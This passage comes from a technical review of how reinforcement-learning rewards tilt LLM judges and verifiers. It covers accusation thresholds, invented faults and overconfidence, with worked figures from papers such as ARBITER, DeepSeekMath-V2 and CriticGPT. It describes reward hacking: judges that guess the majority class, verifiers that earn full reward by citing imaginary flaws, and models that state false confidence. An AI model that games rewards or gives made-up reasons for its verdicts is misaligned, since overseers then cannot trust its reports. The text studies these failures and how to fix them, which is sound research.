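The gate's threshold, 1/(1 + s), also falls when the judge's evidence improves. SOPO trains the judge with hints that should have this effect. When an answer scores below 0.6, a larger model that has been given the correct passages may provide a hint. The hint identifies the first mistaken step in the judge's reasoning and includes a guiding question, without revealing the answer. The judge can then try again, up to six attempts, but each extra attempt reduces its reward by 20%. The judge receives no hints during testing.

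Hints matter most for faulty texts on which every unaided answer scores zero, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all score zero. Easy sound texts, by contrast, readily produce answers that earn 1. A hint can lead some answers about a hard faulty text to a partly correct passage, which gives GRPO a signal to learn from again.

The hints improved the evidence. With them, the 4-billion-parameter judge marked 59.8% of hallucinated characters, compared with 55.1% under GRPO, and precision rose from 66.4% to 67.3%. But its verdicts changed much less. It flagged 82% of faulty texts instead of 80%, and the rate for sound texts stayed at 6%. Its c was +0.32, close to GRPO's +0.35, so it remained nearly as biased toward clearing texts.

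The results for other model sizes don't suggest that hints reliably counter the tilt. Recall rose from 51.0% to 54.5% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but fell from 58.0% to 56.5% in an 8-billion-parameter one. The threshold formula makes this less surprising, because even if accusations of faulty texts earned an average of 0.7 instead of 0.6, the threshold without division would fall only from 0.63 to 0.59. The gate becomes neutral only when nearly every accusation of a faulty text comes with perfect evidence.

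### Requiring the exact fault

Requiring a vulnerability detector to also name the type of weakness makes the gate stricter. *VULPO* describes a preliminary experiment with two rewards for a 4-billion-parameter detector, one for correctly judging whether the code was vulnerable and the other for identifying the right entry in CWE, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. The training data was balanced between vulnerable and non-vulnerable code.

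GRPO made the detector worse than its supervised starting point under both rewards. When the reward required the exact type, the detector learned to call all code safe. The two runs appear to have differed only in the reward, so they are the closest available test of how demanding evidence affects a judge. However, the paper describes the collapse only in words, without error rates for either detector.

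This gate is demanding even for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. In the same paper, DeepSeek-R1 correctly called vulnerable code vulnerable 5,527 times but named the listed type in only 1,907 of those answers. That corresponds to an s of about 0.35 and a threshold of 0.74. The 4-billion-parameter detector probably named the right type even less often.

After supervised tuning and before GRPO, a detector of this size reported the flaw in only 17% of vulnerable functions. Most of its sampled answers would therefore have cleared the code, leaving GRPO few correct accusations to reinforce.

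The final VULPO reward is less strict about the catalogue entry. A wrong answer earns −0.4, and a right one earns 0.4 plus up to 0.6 for locating and explaining the relevant code. The bonus for evidence looks symmetric, because on repaired code the detector can earn the same 0.6 by explaining how the repair prevents the flaw.

The asymmetry is that a right verdict on vulnerable code must identify the flaw that the repair later fixed. If the detector reports a different flaw, it earns −0.4, the same as if it had called the code safe. Suppose it identifies the right flaw in a share s of the cases when it calls vulnerable code vulnerable, and right answers earn equal evidence marks on both classes. The threshold is then 1/(1 + s) again.

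### How much extra weight is too much?

*VULPO* counters the drift toward "safe" by multiplying the advantages on vulnerable code by a weight above 1. Because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, sizes matter and the threshold becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + \text{weight} \times s}$$

The reward is therefore neutral when the weight is 1/s. The values below assume a detector that identifies the right flaw 40% of the time when it flags vulnerable code.

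| Weight on vulnerable code | Threshold for accusing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 0.63 |
| 2.5 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.33 |

This fits the earlier finding that *VULPO*'s results improved as the weight increased, up to a point, and then worsened. *VULPO* mainly measures the share of pairs in which the detector both reports the flaw in the vulnerable version and recognizes that the repaired version lacks it. With a small weight, the detector was conservative, and repeated sampling solved relatively few pairs.

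The paper suggests that too large a weight made the detector concentrate on a few patterns that earned high rewards, so it generalized less well. A simpler explanation follows from the threshold formula. Once the weight exceeds 1/s, the reward favors accusing, so the detector should start reporting flaws in repaired code. The paper doesn't give the rate of false accusations at each weight, which we would need to tell these explanations apart.

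The published results on pairs are enough to calculate both rates for the finished detector. Here, an accusation means reporting the particular flaw that the repair fixed.

| Training | Accuses vulnerable code | Accuses repaired code | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 17% | 5% | 0.67 | +1.28 |
| Supervised, then VULPO | 28% | 12% | 0.61 | +0.89 |

The share of pairs judged correctly rose from 15.0% to 22.6%. Most of the gain seems to come from more frequent accusations, since d′ hardly changed and false accusations more than doubled. The starting detector accused so rarely that accusing more often solved more pairs, even without better discrimination. The indices are only a rough guide here, because the detector has to identify a particular flaw, not just answer yes or no.

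The weights account for less than half of this gain. Reinforcement learning without them raised the share of correct pairs from 15.0% to 19.9%. Adding the class weight raised it to 20.6%, and adding extra weight for samples that the detector usually got wrong raised it to 22.6%. Many of those samples were probably vulnerable code, so the second weight may also have made the detector more likely to call code vulnerable.

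Even with both weights, the detector was still far from neutral. In 66% of pairs it didn't report the flaw in either version. The figure was 88% for the original model and 80% after supervised tuning, so much of this tendency was there before reinforcement learning.

### What ARBITER's gate rewards

Deng and colleagues used the graded gate described earlier to train their code judge, ARBITER. If ARBITER correctly rejects a program but supplies an input that doesn't break it, the reward is still up to 0.20, including 0.15 for a generator that runs and prints a legal input. The reward is 1.00 for a working counterexample with the right failure type, and also for a correct "Accepted" without any evidence.

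The trained judge broke 62.67% of the faulty programs across the test sets. If s is 0.63 and a failed attempt earns 0.20, a correct rejection earns an average of 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.20, or about 0.70. The threshold for accusing is then 1/1.70, or about 0.59, if a false accusation earns nothing.

Deng and colleagues don't state whether that last condition holds. They give a reward, with an extra 0.10, when an input breaks a program that the official tests had accepted, but they don't say whether a legal input that fails to break a sound program still earns the 0.15 for running and being legal. If it does, the threshold is 0.55.

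Both figures are slightly too high, because 62.67% includes faulty programs that the judge accepted and never tried to break. On the hard part of Deng and colleagues' benchmark, the judge succeeded in 86% of its attempts to break faulty programs. With that success rate and no reward for false accusations, the threshold is 0.53. The gate therefore only mildly favors clearing when the judge is good at finding counterexamples.

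### How the gate removes the reward for guessing

Deng and colleagues introduced the gate to solve the opposite problem. Because 85% of the training programs were faulty, a judge rewarded only for its verdict could average a reward of 0.85 by rejecting every program without reading it. In the verdict-only trial described earlier, the share of answers that used no tools rose from 45% to more than 70%, which fits their explanation that the judge had learned to guess the majority class. But they don't report its accuracy for each class, so it's unclear how much it was guessing.

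With the gate, such guessing earns little compared with finding counterexamples that work. A judge that rejects everything and submits legal inputs that expose no fault earns 0.20 on faulty programs, or 0.17 on average over the training set. If it also earns 0.15 for such inputs on sound programs, its average rises only to about 0.19. A judge that accepts everything earns 0.15.

The share of faulty programs that the judge broke rose from 40.61% to 62.67% with training, and the accuracy of its verdicts on Deng and colleagues' benchmark rose from 71.41% to 87.41%. On the hard part of that benchmark, the judge improved on both classes:

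| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs it tried to break | 70% | 92% |
| Attempts that succeeded | 65% | 86% |
| Sound programs it accepted | 61% | 67% |

Some of this improvement comes from the trained judge giving a verdict more often. Going by the published rates, the untrained judge gave no verdict on roughly a tenth of the faulty programs. There is no sign that the gate taught the judge to accept programs it couldn't break.

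The same thing happened over time in another run, which didn't control answer length. Between steps 79 and 179, the share of faulty programs that the judge accepted fell from 17.7% to 11.3%. More reviews were also timing out, which lowers that share automatically, but among reviews that finished, it still fell from about 18.5% to 13.7%.

### Adding a penalty for wrong acceptances

The gate alone penalizes neither kind of error. In the comparison described earlier, Deng and colleagues added a penalty of 0.5 for accepting a faulty program. On hard problems, the penalty raised the share of accepted programs that were correct (precision) from 77.78% to 80.98%, but lowered the share of correct programs that the judge accepted (recall) from 76.67% to 62.86%.

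The size of this shift agrees well with the threshold rule. At s = 0.63, the penalty increases the advantage of rejecting a faulty program over accepting it from 0.70 to 1.20, which lowers the threshold from 0.59 to 0.45. At these judges' d′ of about 1.9, the reward-maximizing c should fall by 0.29. The measured c fell by 0.31, from −0.25 to −0.56. The mix of classes was the same in both runs, so it doesn't affect this prediction.

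Deng and colleagues left the penalty out of the final judge because rejecting correct programs also does harm when the judge must choose the best of several solutions.

### When the class mix outweighs the gate

Both judges had a negative c with or without the penalty, meaning they leaned toward accusing. A gate with a threshold of 0.59 should have made them lean toward clearing. They didn't because 85% of the training mix was faulty. A judge that accuses when the probability of a fault is above 0.59 on that set would accuse above 0.20 on a balanced one.

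On the hard part of the benchmark, the final ARBITER flagged about 93% of the faulty programs and 33% of the sound ones as faulty, which gives a d′ of 1.95 and a c of −0.53. The next table compares this c with the one that would earn the most reward at the same d′.

| Reward and training mix | Reward-maximizing c |
|---|---|
| Gate, equal numbers of faulty and sound programs | +0.18 |
| Gate, 85% faulty | −0.71 |
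| Verdict only, 85% faulty | −0.89 |
| Final ARBITER, measured | −0.53 |

The class mix moves the best c by 0.89, while the gate moves it back by only 0.18. The measured value is much closer to the prediction for the actual training mix than to the one for a balanced set. It is somewhat less extreme than the training-mix prediction, possibly because the judge hadn't fully adapted to the reward or because the test programs differ from the training programs in more than their class mix.

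ARBITER's lean also depends on which programs it reviews. When it selected among solutions written by a 30-billion-parameter model, it rejected 96% of the faulty programs and 11% of the sound ones, for a c of −0.29. When it reviewed revisions by GPT-OSS-120B, it rejected 90% of the faulty programs and 3% of the sound ones, for a c of +0.31. One test set is therefore not enough to establish how strongly a reward has tilted a judge.

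The mix of faulty and sound programs in the training set can also hide a gate's effect from a developer who compares the judge only before and after training. ARBITER accused faulty programs more often after training, even though its gate favored clearing. On a training set with equal numbers of faulty and sound programs, the same gate would reward a slight bias toward clearing.

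## Do trained judges invent faults to support their accusations?

A judge can reject a faulty item for a false reason. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) asked 12 language models to review short modules of Verilog, a language for describing chips. One module handled its reset signal incorrectly. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both called it buggy, but they blamed a construct that Verilog allows and never mentioned the reset. Both verdicts still count as correct in accuracy, the hit rate, d′ and c.

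Only checking the judge's stated reason can reveal this kind of error. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether judges notice that a cited document has been replaced, and it has them choose their reason from a fixed list. A judge that flags the replaced document but gives "content error" as the reason gets no credit. For code, running a counterexample can check the stated reason, but a written criticism of a proof can't be run.

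### A verifier rewarded only for its score

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier to grade mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. The verifier summarizes any faults it finds, then gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs on the same scale. If the verifier's answer had the right format, its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematician's.

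Shao and colleagues point out that the verifier could earn the full reward on a flawed proof while citing faults that did not exist. Suppose it gives eight answers about a fatally flawed proof. Six score the proof 0, with three citing the real flaw and three citing an imaginary one, and the other two score it 1. The first six each earn a reward of 1 and the other two earn 0. GRPO (without division by the standard deviation) therefore gives all six the same advantage of +0.25 and reinforces the imaginary flaws as strongly as the real one.

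*ProofVerifier* (2026) describes a cruder version of the problem. When the reward depended only on the verdict, malformed reasoning sometimes earned full reward, and it could then become more frequent until the model's output degenerated. A second model now screens out malformed answers, but it checks only their fluency, not their mathematics.

Judges are especially prone to reaching the right verdict with a faulty critique because they choose between so few verdicts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *EnGRICH* that a wrong derivation rarely leads to the right answer to a mathematics problem, whereas a judge choosing between two responses can easily pick the right one with an unreliable critique. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter judge from the RM-R1 family picked the right response but gave a flawed critique 44% of the time, compared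 with 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the paper identified flawed critiques by their dissimilarity to human ones, so some of them may have been valid.

### Grading the reasons as well

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole in four steps:

1. They trained a first verifier on the score reward alone.
2. Mathematicians graded that verifier's analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the faults it cited existed and justified its score.
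3. They trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades.
4. They trained the verifier again, this time multiplying its score reward by the meta-verifier's grade.

An analysis gets a grade of 0 if all the faults it cites are unfounded, and 0.5 if only some are. In the example above, the three accusations with an imaginary flaw would now earn 0. Their advantage would drop from +0.25 to −0.375, the same as for the answers that missed the flaw. The advantage of the accusations with the real flaw would rise to +0.625.

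On held-out proofs, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed just as accurate. Given the three possible grades, the share of analyses that lost marks fell from 15–30% to 4–8%. Some of these analyses lost marks for inaccurate wording or a score that didn't match the faults, rather than for invented faults.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the meta-verifier that graded these analyses had also supplied the reward, so the verifier could have learned what the meta-verifier accepts. Shao and colleagues give no grade for the model before its first round of reinforcement learning, so their figures don't show whether the score reward increased the number of invented faults or just failed to reduce it.

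### Does the multiplier favor clearing?

A verifier that accepts a proof has no faults to justify. Under its instructions, the meta-verifier must treat an analysis that reports no errors as reasonable, "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. An acceptance therefore gets full marks for its reasons automatically, and the multiplier can lower the reward only for an accusation, depending on how well the verifier supports it.

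The thresholds below are calculated from Elkan's rule and don't come from the paper. Let m be the average grade for the reasons behind a correct accusation, and assume the faults cited against a sound proof are always graded 0.

| Average grade m | Threshold if the proof is either fatally flawed or sound | Threshold if the proof either has a minor error or is sound |
|---|---|---|
| No multiplier | 0.50 | 0.50 |
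| 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

The multiplier, m, barely matters for fatal flaws once the verifier's reasons are good. It matters much more for minor errors, because a verifier that gives a perfect score to a proof with a minor error still earns 0.5, while one that correctly reports the error earns m. With the multiplier, wrongly reporting a minor error in a sound proof earns nothing instead of 0.5. The true m was probably below the published averages, because those include analyses of sound proofs.

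It is unknown whether the verifier became more lenient. Shao and colleagues report that its overall score accuracy didn't change, but they don't give separate rates for accepting sound proofs and rejecting flawed ones. The verifier could have missed more faults and made fewer false accusations, leaving its overall accuracy the same.

The labeling procedure would partly compensate for a lenient verifier. For each new proof, the verifier produces several independent analyses, and the meta-verifier checks any faults they report. The proof gets the lowest score that enough of the confirmed analyses support, so a fault missed in one analysis can still be found in another. Without the meta-verifier's check, this procedure would also accumulate invented faults. If each analysis had a 10% chance of inventing a fault in a sound proof, eight analyses would produce at least one invented fault for 57%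 of sound proofs.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *AdvancedMathBench*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter proof verifier with GRPO under two rewards, one for the verdict alone and one that also depended on the reasons given for it. Another model graded the reasons by comparing them with an expert's analysis of the same proof. The rejection rates follow from their published results on 94 held-out proofs, and d′ and c are calculated from those rates.

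| Training | Rejects invalid proofs | Rejects valid proofs | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 23.9% | 0.75 | +0.33 |
| Reward for the verdict | 67.3% | 34.5% | 0.85 | −0.02 |
| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 72.1% | 33.9% | 1.00 | −0.09 |

Rewarding this verifier for its reasons did not make it accept more proofs. If anything, it rejected slightly more of the invalid ones. But if about half of the 94 proofs were invalid, the difference between the two rewards is about two proofs, which is too few to rule out a small shift toward accepting or rejecting proofs.

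Other designs use the same grades differently. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) also multiplies the reward by the grade, but its judge picks the better of two responses, so neither verdict is an accusation. Li and colleagues instead give this kind of judge 1 for a right verdict plus a bonus for the quality of its critique.

For a judge of faults, the additive form would distort verdicts less. With a maximum bonus of 0.5, m = 0.7 and full marks for the reasons behind a clearance, the threshold would be 0.53, compared with 0.59 under the multiplier. But a correct accusation with wholly invented reasons would still earn a reward of 1.

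*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) adds a reward based on how often the model corrects its answer after reading the critique, rather than grading the critique's reasons directly. A false critique can still earn this reward if a second attempt alone is enough to fix the answer.

### CriticGPT

In earlier work, human graders checked the reasons. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family that comments on code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written programs and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT was trained by reinforcement learning to score well on it.

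CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. But its critiques contained invented bugs and nitpicks much more often than human critiques. ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic, produced them even more often. People working with CriticGPT produced them less often than CriticGPT alone, but more often than people working without it.

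In one example, CriticGPT correctly reported that a function meant to restrict access to one folder could let users reach other folders. It also objected that the function opened files only for reading, which was all the task required. A contractor who was asked only whether the critique found the security hole would have given it full marks.

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug but also more likely to include a false claim. They could adjust this balance without retraining by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest reward-model score plus a bonus for each passage it criticized. A larger bonus produced more thorough critiques with more spurious claims. Without this search, CriticGPT made fewer false claims than ChatGPT but could be less thorough.

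OpenAI's later code reviewer deliberately leaves some bugs unreported to avoid false alarms. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers will stop using a noisy reviewer. It proposes that the reviewer comment only when the expected saving from catching a real bug exceeds the effort of checking the comment plus the expected harm from a false alarm. For example, if catching a real bug saves 10 units, checking a comment takes 1 and a false alarm does another 4 units of harm, the reviewer should comment when it is at least 36% sure the bug is real.

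In human evaluations, the trained code reviewer made fewer incorrect comments than GPT-5 did when given a default prompt and only the proposed changes. Inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. That figure measures usefulness more than correctness, since a programmer can ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. Trębacz and colleagues consider oversensitivity acceptable in a model that only checks code during training, so a judge built for that purpose may be a poor reviewer for people.

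### Training on faulty programs alone

The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to find faults that aren't there comes from program repair. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) trained models with GRPO only on buggy programs, and rewarded them when the repaired program passed its tests. It then asked the models to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct. The table shows how often each model left a correct program unchanged.

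| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Reward for passing tests | Added reward for precise edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 30.6% | 19.3% | 48.0% |
| 9 billion | 36.6% | 30.7% | 51.6% |
| 27 billion | 31.1% | 26.9% | 45.8% |

The training data contained no correct programs, so the models never lost reward for editing one. Under similar conditions, Bottman and Oblomkov's code judge learned to call everything buggy. The added reward depends partly on how many of the edited lines the repair needed. It made the models edit correct programs less, even though they still saw none in training.

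An edit is not quite an accusation, especially when the request to fix a program implies that it has a bug. Many of the extra edits were harmless. After training with the test reward, the 4-billion-parameter model changed more correct programs but broke slightly fewer of them (17.8%, down from 19.3%).

### How often do models invent faults now?

Mahmud's audit covers 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts from the 12 models. Two of those models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the explanations with their sources hidden, and a third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, settled disagreements. About 94% of the explanations named the real defect. The graders labeled 50 as false, and a person checked all 50 and confirmed 48. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5 without extended thinking named the real defect every time.

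Invented faults were much more common on correct modules, which the models rejected 325 times. GPT-4.1 rejected 59% of the correct modules, often by misapplying a language rule or adding a requirement that wasn't in the specification. Only eight or nine of its 112 correct accusations rested on a false claim. On these short modules, a model inclined to accuse usually named the real bug when there was one. Counting only right verdicts with false reasons therefore misses most of the invented faults.

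Some of the invented faults seem to be justifications for a verdict the judge had already given. Mahmud's standard prompt required the verdict before the reason, and in 15 responses the explanation contradicted the verdict. When the prompt instead required tracing the logic before deciding, GPT-4.1's false accusations fell from 59% to 19%, but its missed bugs rose from 2% to 9%.

False or incomplete reasons are more common on harder material. Kong and colleagues tested 11 models on 888 proofs at university and doctoral level. The share of invalid proofs that the models correctly rejected fell by 12.3 points on average when their reasons also had to agree with an expert's. For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, the share fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so a quarter of its rejections of invalid proofs had reasons that didn't agree with the expert's. The share of valid proofs it accepted didn't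 change.

A rejection can fail this check because its reasons are incomplete, so not every failure involves an invented fault. When GPT-5.5 rejected valid proofs, it usually exaggerated a real feature of the proof. It was too strict in 94 of 95 such cases, often treating a customary omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error.

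## Do trained judges become overconfident when they accuse?

A reward that favors accusing makes a judge accuse in more doubtful cases, so more of its accusations will be wrong. Whether the judge also states too much confidence in them depends on how the reward treats confidence. The usual reward for correct verdicts pushes a judge toward certainty, whichever verdict it gives. A well-designed confidence reward can keep the judge's stated confidence accurate, but it doesn't stop the judge from accusing too readily.

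### Three measures of confidence

Stated confidence is a number the judge writes in its answer, such as 90%. The probability of the verdict word is the probability the model assigns to "faulty" when it writes that word. Agreement is the share of repeated answers that reach the same verdict, so if nine of ten sampled answers accuse, agreement is 90%.

If the judge writes its verdict first, the verdict word's probability and the agreement across repeated samples measure the same thing, apart from sampling noise. If the judge reasons first, the two can differ, because each line of reasoning may end in a near-certain verdict word even though different lines reach different verdicts.

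Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They group verdicts by confidence, find each group's gap between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps. A judge that is always 95% confident and right 70% of the time has an error of 0.25.

### Why the usual reward makes verdicts unanimous

According to Bottman and Oblomkov's formula, training pushes a judge toward the verdict with the higher average reward until its sampled verdicts agree, even if the judge is unsure. If an item has a 60% chance of being faulty, a judge that always accuses earns an average of 0.60 under a plain verdict reward, while one that accuses in only 60% of its answers, to match the uncertainty, earns 0.52.

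A penalty for drifting from the starting model could hold the judge at 60% only if it were very strong. By the earlier log-odds formula, a judge that starts at even odds would need a β of about 0.5, 500 times the value Yuan and colleagues used.

An evidence bonus skews this overconfidence toward accusations. With the bonus used in earlier examples (w = 1, s = 0.6), the threshold is 0.385, so a fully trained judge would unanimously accuse an item with a 39% chance of being faulty. Even its least certain clearance would be about 61% likely to be right. The strict gate has the opposite effect. Its threshold is 0.625, so the judge would unanimously clear some items that are probably faulty.

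The usual reward does not depend on the judge's stated confidence, so it gives the judge no direct incentive to raise or lower it. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that this reward does not penalize confident errors more than other errors. Stated confidence can therefore stay the same throughout, as in Canale's security models, which stated 0.9 in every answer.

### Measurements on trained judges

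In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) trained models to label prompts as safe or unsafe, with a reward of 1 for the right label. They used the probability of the verdict word as the model's confidence. The table compares each model's calibration error with its share of wrong verdicts on a moderation test set.

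| Model size (parameters) | Before training: wrong / calibration error | Supervised: wrong / calibration error | GRPO: wrong / calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 17.8% / 16.2% | 16.3% / 3.5% | 12.2% / 12.2% |
| 4 billion | 25.9% / 24.3% | 12.5% / 5.3% | 11.0% / 11.0% |
| 8 billion | 18.2% / 17.3% | 11.9% / 3.9% | 11.2% / 10.7% |

After GRPO, the calibration error nearly equals the share of wrong verdicts, as happens when a model is almost 100% confident in every verdict. Its confidence is therefore almost useless for telling which verdicts are wrong.

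This overconfidence existed before GRPO training, when the verdict word had a probability above 0.99 in at least 95% of sampled answers. To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another example that had reached the opposite label. The verdict flipped in 92–100% of the moderation cases, and the new verdict word again had a probability close to 1. The verdict word evidently follows from the conclusion of the reasoning, without any separate assessment of whether that conclusion is right. The supervised models wrote only a label, so the lack of reasoning may explain their better calibration as much as the training method does.

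The results for stated confidence and agreement are more mixed. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compared judges from the J1 family with the same underlying models given only a prompt. The calibration errors below are for choosing the correct response out of two, with agreement measured over ten samples.

| Underlying model | Stated confidence: prompted | Stated confidence: J1 | Agreement: prompted | Agreement: J1 |
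|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.174 | 0.213 | 0.170 | 0.260 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 0.108 | 0.105 | 0.145 | 0.130 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.131 | 0.074 | 0.208 | 0.144 |

Training a judge on its verdicts doesn't always increase its calibration error. The smallest judge became worse calibrated, but the largest improved. The prompted models were already overconfident, and high confidence is better justified when a judge is more accurate. A simple classifier using the judges' internal activations reached errors of 0.018 to 0.069 for the three J1 judges, so the activations contain better information about the judges' reliability than their expressed confidence does.

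### Comparing accusations with clearances

If a judge is equally confident in all its verdicts, it is more overconfident in the kind of verdict it gets wrong more often. A reward that favors accusing makes accusations less accurate, so it also makes the judge more overconfident when it accuses, even if the reward doesn't depend on confidence.

The ARBITER runs with and without a penalty for missed faults show how large this effect could be. The penalty raised the share of accusations that were wrong from 12% to 17% and lowered the share of clearances that were wrong from 22% to 19%. If ARBITER were always fully confident, these shares would equal its overconfidence in each verdict, so the penalty would have made it more overconfident when accusing and less when clearing. Even with the penalty, it would have been slightly more overconfident when clearing, so a judge tilted toward accusing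 isn't necessarily more overconfident in its accusations than in its clearances.

On the main test set, about 64% of the accusations made by Yuan and colleagues' fact-checker were right, compared with about 75% of its clearances. In one of the paper's sample accusations, the fact-checker gave its confidence as 0.85. If that is typical, it is overconfident by about 20 percentage points when it accuses.

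The closest published measurement, in *Safety-Flag* (2026), splits calibration by the item's true class instead of by verdict. Among the content moderators tested, a Llama model that flags too much had a calibration error of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. This shows that a pooled figure can hide a large imbalance, but a split by true class exaggerates the problem. Suppose a judge states 70% confidence in its accusations, and 70% of them are right. On sound items alone, every accusation is wrong, so the judge appears overconfident by 70 points despite being perfectly calibrated. Grouping items by the judge's verdict is more useful, but no such measurement seems to exist for a judge trained by reinforcement learning.

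### Rewarding honest confidence

A designer who wants honest confidence can use a proper scoring rule, a payment under which stating the true probability earns the most on average. The best-known one is the Brier score. If the judge states confidence γ, it loses (1 − γ)² when its verdict is right and γ² when it is wrong. If the verdict has probability p of being right, the average loss is

$$p(1-\gamma)^2 + (1-p)\gamma^2 = (\gamma - p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

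The last term doesn't depend on γ, and the squared term is smallest when γ = p.

Yuan and colleagues' confidence term lacks this property. It adds 0.15γ for a right verdict and subtracts 0.10γ for a wrong one, for an average of

$$\gamma\,(0.25p - 0.10)$$

This is a straight line in γ, so the best choice is always at one end of its range. The judge should state full confidence if p is above 0.4 and zero confidence if it is below. With only two possible verdicts, the more likely one is right at least half the time, so a judge that maximizes reward states 100% confidence in every answer. The table shows the average reward for a verdict with a 70% chance of being right.

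| Stated confidence | Brier score | Yuan and colleagues' term |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.038 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.053 |
| 90% | −0.25 | 0.068 |
| 100% | −0.30 | 0.075 |

Yuan and colleagues justify the unequal weights by saying that confident errors are very harmful in safety-critical work. That reason supports putting the larger weight on errors, but they put it on right verdicts. Swapping the weights would move the switch from 0.4 to 0.6, but the best confidence to state would still be either zero or full. In sample outputs for one claim, the judge stated a confidence of 0.7 before GRPO and 0.92 after. The change is in the direction the term encourages, but one claim is very weak evidence.

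The remedy that Yaldiz and colleagues propose removes only half of the overconfidence, even if training works perfectly. They train the verdict word's probability toward 1 when the verdict is right and toward an even split between the labels when it is wrong. For a judge with two labels, a verdict that is right with probability p gets an average target of p + (1 − p)/2, so a verdict that is right 70% of the time gets a target of 85%. In the moderation experiment, calibration error fell from about 11–12% to 7–9%.

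### How dividing by the standard deviation undoes a proper rule

A proper scoring rule works only if the training algorithm preserves the relative sizes of the rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* by inventing 20 categories of question, each with its own probability of a "yes" outcome, and training a minimal model to state that probability. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome, which is also a proper rule.

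With the original GRPO, the model learned to state the highest available probability when "yes" was more likely than not, and the lowest when it wasn't. The calibration error was 0.24, compared with 0.002 without the division by the standard deviation. The same thing happened with a 4-billion-parameter language model trained to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. Its calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it, while accuracy was nearly the same.

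An example worked out here with the Brier score shows the mechanism. Suppose the true chance of "yes" is 70%, and half the answers in a group say 70% while the other half say 90%. Saying 90% scores 0.08 higher than saying 70% if the outcome is "yes" and 0.32 lower if it is "no". The average difference is 0.7 × 0.08 − 0.3 × 0.32 = −0.04, so the honest answer of 70% is better. But dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores makes both gaps the same size. Saying 90% then scores higher 70% of the time and lower by the same amount 30% of the time, so training reinforces it.

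A judge that can't tell several programs apart faces the same problem, even though a program's correctness isn't a matter of chance. If 70% of those programs are faulty, then for the judge each label is effectively a random draw with a 70% chance of being "faulty". Bereket and Leskovec calculated that division biases the Brier score in the same way, though they trained models only with the logarithmic score.

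*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure. The prompt gives a target accuracy t, and the model can answer or decline. A right answer scores 1, declining scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so the penalty is 1 at a target of 50% and 9 at 90%. With division, models declined equally often whatever the target. Without it, and with the rewards for high targets scaled down to keep training stable, a 4-billion-parameter model declined 19% of questions at a target of 10% and 49% at a target of 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still below the 90% target.

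### Training with a Brier term

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) add a Brier penalty to the usual reward for correctness. If the model states confidence γ, a right answer gets 1 − (1 − γ)² and a wrong one gets −γ². When the stated confidence is honest, an answer with probability p of being right gets p² on average, so the answer most likely to be right is still the best one to give. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, on questions whose supporting paragraphs were sometimes missing.

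| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right answers plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

With the usual reward, the calibration error again equals the share of wrong answers, so the model must have stated nearly full confidence throughout. Adding the Brier term almost eliminated the error on the training task with little loss of accuracy, but an error of 0.21 remained on unfamiliar questions. Changing the reward reduced the error much more than changing the prompt did. Asking the conventionally trained model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

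Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, calling an item faulty with 10% confidence earns as much as calling it sound with 90% confidence, so the reward doesn't favor the likelier verdict. Damani and colleagues warn that models trained only for calibration could deliberately give wrong answers with zero confidence.

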